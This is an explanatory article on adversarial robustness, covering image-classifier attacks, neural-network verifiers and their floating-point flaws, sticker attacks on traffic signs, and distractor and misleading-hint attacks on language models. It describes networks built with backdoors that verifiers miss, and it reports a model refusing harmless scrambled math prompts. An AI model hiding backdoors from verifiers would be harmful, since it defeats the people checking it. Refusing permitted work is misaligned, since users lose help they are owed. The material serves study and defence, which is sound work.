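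Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label, though people don't notice them and an attacker can easily alter them. To test this, they built a training set of altered pictures whose labels nearly all looked wrong to a person. For example, they changed a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about the categories.

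Preetum Nakkiran replied with adversarial changes that contained no such information, so at least some adversarial changes exploit plain errors in the network. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains how small changes add up and the other explains why training makes a network rely on faint patterns. If the second account is right, a network that ignores those patterns will lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs.

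### Training on attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training. Madry and colleagues (2017) described it as choosing the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the network, and L is a penalty for wrong answers. The inner part looks for the most harmful change δ that alters no input by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on the changed image.

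Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so programmers approximate it. They move every input a small step in the direction that raises the penalty, reduce any change larger than ε to ε, and repeat. They run this attack on each batch of images during training, which makes training much slower than usual.

Many other defences seemed to work until somebody designed an attack for them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. An attack normally measures how the classifier's scores respond to a tiny change in each value, but changing 0.52 to 0.521 has no effect because both round to 0.5. The attack therefore finds no direction to move in, although images that fool the classifier still exist. An adaptive attacker calculates the directions as if there were no rounding, then tries the resulting image on the real system.

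Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this kind of weakness in seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Inventors find it hard to attack their own defence well because they have to look for an approach they did not think of when they designed it.

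### What robustness costs

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of its models with the best ordinary classifiers. The table gives averages for the defended models on three standard collections of photographs, where CIFAR-10 has ten categories, CIFAR-100 has a hundred and ImageNet has a thousand:

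| | Largest change per input | Defended models, unaltered images | Defended models, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The averages include old and weak models. The comparison's entries end in 2024, and its most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of images under attack. So it still mislabels about a quarter of the images under attack, even though CIFAR-10 is an easy test by current standards.

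Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model often has a better design as well. Compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design, robust models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. That is still a large loss for a company that doesn't expect anyone to attack its classifier.

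Accuracy figures measured under attack are upper limits, because a better attack could find more images that the classifier gets wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy from about 60% down to 48% for one earlier defence on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

### What a certificate promises

A neural network verifier is meant to replace these upper limits with a proof. The user supplies a network, a photograph and a distance ε. If the verifier succeeds, it certifies that no image within ε of the photograph gets a different label. Most verifiers measure distance as the largest change to any single input value.

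The certificate does not guarantee that the label is right. It also covers only images close to the certified photograph, so a photograph of the same object from another angle needs its own certificate.

A simple verifier works with ranges. If one input lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and another between 0.2 and 0.4, the first minus the second must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If this difference is the lead of "cat" over "dog", it is always positive, and the verifier can issue the certificate.

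Ranges can be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, this method puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it doesn't track that both numbers are the same. It can therefore fail to certify an image that is safe. Verifiers with this limitation are called incomplete. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the claim or finds a counterexample, usually by splitting the problem into cases. A typical unit in a network passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so k units whose inputs could be positive or negative can require up to 2^k cases.

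Complete verification is slow. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six classifiers trained to be certifiable. A leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each task and failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000. For changes of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images, it certified correct labels for at most 35.49% of images on any network, and the network with that result classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The top RobustBench model scores far higher against changes of the same size, but nobody has proved that a stronger attack would not lower its score.

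### Images that a verifier had ruled out

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula in exact real numbers, whereas computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic and round the result of almost every step. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. The number 2^24 = 16,777,216 fits, but 2^24 + 1 needs 25 digits, so the computer rounds it back to 2^24. As a result,

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

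In exact arithmetic both answers are 1. Rounding can also break simple mathematical properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in single precision it sometimes does.

Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for an image where a tiny error is enough. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this to a complete verifier called MIPVerify:

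1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image within the certified distance where the correct label had almost no lead.
3. They made random changes to this image, each no larger than 0.0000002 per input, and kept those that reduced the lead. They stopped if the network gave a wrong label.

Jia and Rinard ran each network in five ways on ordinary processors and graphics chips, which made 320 cases across 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network mislabelled, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

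Jia and Rinard rejected using a safety margin, such as verifying a distance of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, and someone who designs the network can make the effect of the errors much larger.

### Networks that recognise the computer they run on

A company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier. The attacker can then choose the weights as well as the images.

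In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger in the image. They chose the weights so that rounding in the verifier MIPVerify's calculations concealed the backdoor. They also suggested defending against this particular attack by changing the weights very slightly before verification.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) later tested that network on other verifiers. Of the eight set-ups that returned a result, three missed the backdoor, including MIPVerify. Those three relied on general-purpose optimisation software, while verifiers that only tracked ranges did not miss it.

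Szász and colleagues then designed backdoors that exploit a different problem. Even if a verifier calculates the exact result correctly, the network may give another result on a real computer. They added a small detector to a network that reads handwritten digits. The detector computes a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, a format with more digits. One version of the network labelled 98.11% of digits correctly in double precision but only 0.11% in single precision, where the detector switched on a backdoor that changed the labels without the attacker having to alter any image.

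Other versions detected the order in which the computer added numbers. On the same graphics chip with the same software, one network scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time, which changed the order of addition.

Szász and colleagues gave these networks to ten verifier set-ups, with 100 test digits each:

| What triggers the backdoor | Set-ups that missed it |
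|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to verify | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The backdoor in the hardest version did not activate in any of the eight computing environments that the team tried, so the last row shows a gap in the proofs but not a working attack. The precision backdoor did work, and none of the set-ups detected it.

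### How much an honest user should worry

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how often rounding makes certificates false when nobody has tampered with the network. The certifier in this study was itself formally verified and used exact arithmetic. It calculates a number L that limits how quickly one label's lead over another can shrink as the image changes. It certifies the image if

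lead > L·ε.

For example, if "cat" leads by 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change. (Distance here combines the changes to all inputs, as in ordinary geometry.)

Murray found false certificates on three normally trained networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search at the standard distances found no false certificate for any test image.

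Murray then changed the digit network by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. The values 1,000,000.30 and 1,000,000.32 therefore both round to 1,000,000.3125, and the subtraction can't restore the difference between them.

The altered network still labelled 98.33% of digits correctly, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 at the standard distance. At least 24 of those certificates were false. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

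For a company that trains its own network, rounding is probably a small risk compared with the risk from images outside the certified distance. A company that accepts a network from a stranger has much more reason to worry about rounding.

### Counterexamples planted as a test

Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce false certificates. These are hard to notice when one verifier certifies a difficult case and nobody can find a counterexample, because there is no known answer to check the certificate against. At a 2023 competition, for example, the verifier Marabou certified every case in one set of tests, and the organisers later found that its results were unsound.

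Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by planting their own counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong labels on secretly chosen inputs and correct labels on the inputs around them. They ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and kept only the cases in which the attacks found no counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, and any certificate that covers one of them must be false.

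In tests of four verifiers, three issued false certificates: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two failed on the same networks, a common-mode failure caused by a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library they both used. The bug affected layers that slide a window across the image and average the numbers inside it. The library handled every such layer as if the window moved by its full width each time, which is wrong when neighbouring windows overlap. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Nobody has established what went wrong in Marabou, though its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an outside solver.

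The planted cases had only 10 to 75 inputs, so they don't show how often a verifier would fail on real photographs. The 2026 competition covered a wider range of problems and gives some idea of how often verifiers fail on them. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases correctly and had one such failure, while Agate, an early version of a new verifier, had 955.

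### Repairing the certificates

The three repairs Jia and Rinard proposed include using exact arithmetic in both the verifier and the network, which would probably be too slow. Another is to have the verifier round every limit in the cautious direction, so that its ranges cover any rounding error in the network. This works only if the verifier accounts for how the network's software does its calculations.

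The third repair restricts the network's values to multiples of a fixed step. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01, and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. The verifier and the network then agree on every result, but researchers know less about how to train such networks well than ordinary ones.

Szász and colleagues offered no fix of their own, but they thought verifiers would have to assume that the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, and follow that order exactly.

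Murray kept the exact calculation and added an allowance for rounding, so the lead has to exceed L·ε by more than the rounding errors could remove. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had shown to be false. It rejected few correct certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements recovered most of them. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code. The method also covers only some simple kinds of network.

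The competition's organisers have had to account for rounding when judging results. An image very close to the boundary between two labels may be a counterexample on one computer but not on another, so in 2026 they checked every counterexample with fixed versions of the software. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does. Such proofs would expose mistakes like the one in auto_LiRPA, but they would not account for the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic unless the statement they prove describes the network as it actually runs.

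### Stickers on stop signs

In laboratory attacks, the attacker usually knows everything about the network and controls every pixel. Someone who wants to fool a car has to print a sticker that works from different distances and in changing light, usually without access to the car's software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving conditions.

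Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car, and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed each sticker using two publicly available networks. They then drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and repeated every test three times.

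Only two of 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% in tests of stickers on networks other than the ones used to design them. But the two stickers that worked did so in all three runs, both against stop signs and on the same car model, so the overall rate understates the risk for that model.

Wang and colleagues suggested that memory was one reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute. A sticker therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments, and the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9^10, or about 35%.

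Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and the car that two stickers fooled had it. The stickers may have worked poorly because the cars' networks were so different from the ones used to design them. If so, an attacker who could practise on the actual car might do better.

Memory also makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because the car only has to recognise it once. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of being recognised at each of ten independent moments, the chance that the car recognises it at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Wang and colleagues analysed such attacks mathematically but did not test them on the four cars.

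## Language models that solve hard problems and fail on altered ones

A language model continues a text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. The best models can solve difficult competition mathematics, and many of them, known as reasoning models, write out long working before they answer. But as with an image classifier, nobody wrote down the rule the model follows, so a high score on ordinary problems doesn't show what it learned. Researchers test what a model has learned by altering a problem in a way that should leave its answer unchanged.

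### Competition problems in scrambled text

The strongest models of early 2026 mostly cope with alterations that researchers choose in advance. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from a well-known American school competition and rewrote each one in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed in the words of a second problem, or wrote the text into a grid that had to be read in a zigzag. A simple program could undo every change, and the prompt included decoding instructions where necessary.

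| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude refused most of the prompts that rearranged individual characters, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attacks. A refusal is unhelpful but not wrong, just as a proof checker can be sound even if it declines a true theorem. The 52% is therefore a poor measure of how often Claude reasons incorrectly.

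The results for Qwen3 and Nemotron, smaller models that anyone can download, are also hard to interpret, because a model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem and may fail at either stage. Even Gemini's score on one year's problems fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid to 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the drop must have come from the decoding.

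Some errors may also come from the length limit. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached about 32,000 tokens. In one task, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so many of its answers probably hit the limit. A higher limit might have let it answer a few correctly, although they describe much of this output as unproductive loops.

They therefore ran a second test with ordinary text and a limit of 128,000 tokens. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt and graded only the last answer. All the downloadable models were less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve others first. This is better evidence of a weakness in reasoning, because the models had nothing to decode.

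### Irrelevant numbers and misleading hints

Unlike scrambled text, which is obviously unusual, an extra sentence can look like part of the problem. In *DAGGER* (2026), researchers added such sentences to Bengali word problems. The accuracy of one small model without special training in reasoning fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Reasoning models did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points, and they used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful additions gave numbers for something closely related to the subject. For instance, a problem about how many mangoes a girl has left might also include how many her brother has.

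These additions were not aimed at a particular model. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a small model to write hints that would mislead it. The same model played both sides, writing a hint for a problem and then trying to solve the problem with that hint. The reward for a hint was

success rate without the hint − success rate with it.

If the model solved a problem in all eight attempts without the hint and in two of eight with it, the hint scored 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the model solved the problem only once in eight attempts without a hint, no hint could score more than 0.125. Training therefore favoured hints that made the model fail problems it could normally solve. These hints were usually half-true mathematical statements that suggested a plausible shortcut.

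The hints also worked on much stronger models, lowering the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash by roughly four to five percentage points. Attacks on image classifiers cause much larger losses, but these hints were developed against a model with only about four billion weights, and hints developed directly against the stronger models might do more damage. Both of the stronger models date from late 2025, so the result doesn't show how the newest ones would do.

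An average loss of five points also understates what an attacker could do with repeated attempts, since only one has to work. If each new hint had an independent 5% chance of making the model get a particular problem wrong, an attacker who could try 20 hints and see the results would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real hints are not independent, and the model may solve some problems whatever the hint.

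Zhang and colleagues also compared hints that changed during training with hints written once at the start. The fixed hints became less useful once the model learned to get past them, even when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had written them. This suggests that a model that resists earlier alterations may still fail on new ones, as defended image classifiers often do.

Training against changing hints raised the small model's average score on seven sets of unaltered mathematics problems from 47.8% to 58.0%, compared with 53.7% for the best ordinary training on the same budget. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually become less accurate when developers train them on attacks. The training only partly protected the model against distracting text. It reduced the resulting drop in score by about half on a broad set of academic questions, but by only about 15% on elementary science questions.

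A hint in the prompt does not change the mathematics, and a good solver should detect when the hint leads to a contradiction. Relying on the prompt is defensible when the model is following a clear instruction.

### The sentence about cats

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding distracting sentences to a passage could mislead programs that answered questions about it. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) recounts that by 2023 researchers had found the same weakness in language models solving school mathematics. The well-known *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) later showed that models became less accurate when problems included added clauses with irrelevant numbers.

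Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that an attacker could add to any problem. Searching directly on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, would have been slow and expensive because R1 writes so much before answering. They searched on a cheaper model from the same company, DeepSeek V3:

1. They collected 1,618 problems that V3 answered correctly. A third model, GPT-4o, added text to each problem, and a judging program compared V3's new answer with the known one. GPT-4o had up to 20 attempts per problem, and it found 574 altered problems that V3 got wrong.
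2. They gave these 574 to R1, which got 114 wrong. Altered pictures can transfer from one image classifier to another in a similar way.
3. People checked whether the altered problems still meant the same thing, and solved them independently. Only 60% had kept their meaning, and R1 was really wrong on about 80% of those.
4. From the successful alterations, the team chose three sentences that did not depend on the problem.

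If the percentages in step 3 apply to all 114 problems, about 55 were genuine errors, nearly 10% of the 574. R1's usual error rate on a different sample was 1.5%. The comparison is rough because problems where V3 could be tricked may also be harder for R1.

The three sentences were a reminder to save at least 20% of earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The question had a striking effect on a geometry problem. In triangle ABC, AB is 86 and AC is 97. A circle around A with radius 86 crosses BC at B and at another point, X. The lengths BX and CX are whole numbers, and the solver has to find BC.

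A standard theorem gives

CX × BC = 97² − 86² = 2,013 = 33 × 61.

BC must divide 2,013, be longer than CX, and be shorter than 86 + 97 = 183, so it must be 61. R1 found this answer in 2,346 tokens. After the team added the question about 175, R1 misapplied the theorem, reached a contradiction, and wrote that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175". After 16,420 tokens, it answered 175, which does not divide 2,013.

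### How much the added sentences explain

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reports results for the three sentences on 225 problems. The table shows error rates as multiples of each model's usual rate. The second model is a smaller one trained on R1's answers.

| | Savings reminder | Cats | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Smaller model | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

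The table shows no increase in R1's chance of a wrong answer when the cat sentence is added, and a modest increase for the smaller model. It doesn't support the claim in that version's summary that the sentence more than doubles the chance.

The last column is also less impressive than it looks. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% if any of the three sentences could produce the error. But three attempts give a model three chances to go wrong. If 1.5% is its chance of an error on a single attempt, and errors are independent, harmless additions would give

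1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%.

Errors tend to recur on the same difficult problems, so the true figure for harmless additions would probably be lower. The separate columns are still a safer guide, and even the most effective single sentence raised R1's errors only from about three problems in 225 to about seven.

The evidence on answer length covers more models. With an added sentence, the answer was more than twice as long as the original answer in 16.2% of cases for R1, 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 32.5% for the smaller model. Some of the increase may be ordinary variation between runs, but users who pay by the token would still pay for the longer answers.

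Ambiguity is a more basic problem, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Kim spends $25,000 on opening a store and has expenses of $1,500 a month. She recovers the $25,000 in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be 25,000/10 + 1,500 = $4,000. After the savings reminder, V3 answered $4,625. The paper counts this as an error, but the number is exactly what one gets if Kim saves 20% of her profit and uses the rest to recover her costs:

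2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625.

A reader could reasonably take the reminder as a condition in a problem about money, though it is plainly irrelevant in one about triangles. A sentence that can be added to any problem may therefore not be harmless in all of them, so people have to check each combination of sentence and problem.

### Chess positions turned around

Most of these tests need a known answer. When a model writes a formal proof, a proof checker can check it without one, but most answers don't come with a formal proof. Another approach is to ask two questions that must have the same answer. If the model gives different answers, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The researchers who tested C compilers with random programs used the same idea when they compared results across compilers.

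The size of the disagreement also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose the true value is v and the model answers a and b. Then

|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|,

so at least one answer is off by half the difference or more. Agreement proves much less, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six language models that scored chess positions. One test rotated the board by 180 degrees, so that a king on e1 moved to d8. The researchers removed the pawns, which would make the test unfair because they move in only one direction. The models read each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row. Rotation changes this text completely but should not change who is winning.

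Chess programs measure an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, and a bishop or knight is worth about 300. Each model's scores for a position and its rotated copy were within 300 of each other in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Both positions should get the same score, so if a model gives one +400 and the other −200, at least one score is wrong by 300 or more.

Many models also failed to read the rotated positions. They declined to score 1,367 of them, compared with 355 of the originals. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one.

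Hu and colleagues also measured accuracy by comparing the models' scores with those of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They left rotation out of the comparison between accuracy and consistency, because so many answers were missing, and used four other tests, including mirroring the board and swapping the colours. Both measures gave the same ranking from third place down, but the top two models swapped places:

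| | Average error against Stockfish | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 |

Accuracy therefore predicted consistency well on those four tests, at least among these six models, but it did not predict the failure on rotated boards. GPT-5.1 had the second-best accuracy, yet only 14 of its 500 rotated pairs were consistent.

The study may overstate how unstable newer models are. Five of the six ran without extended reasoning, and each was given each input only once, so some disagreements may be random variation between runs. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason but came fifth on both measures, and 144 of its calls failed because they reached the token limit. Also, 223 of the original rotation positions allowed castling, while their rotated copies did not. The study kept such a pair only if Stockfish scored both positions about equally,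 so these pairs were nearly, but not exactly, equivalent.

Chess programs that easily beat people have failed similar tests. Earlier researchers found that Stockfish could score equivalent positions differently, but a later team found that it was much more consistent when it searched further ahead. Longer reasoning might help language models in the same way. Repeating the rotation test with reasoning switched on would test this directly.
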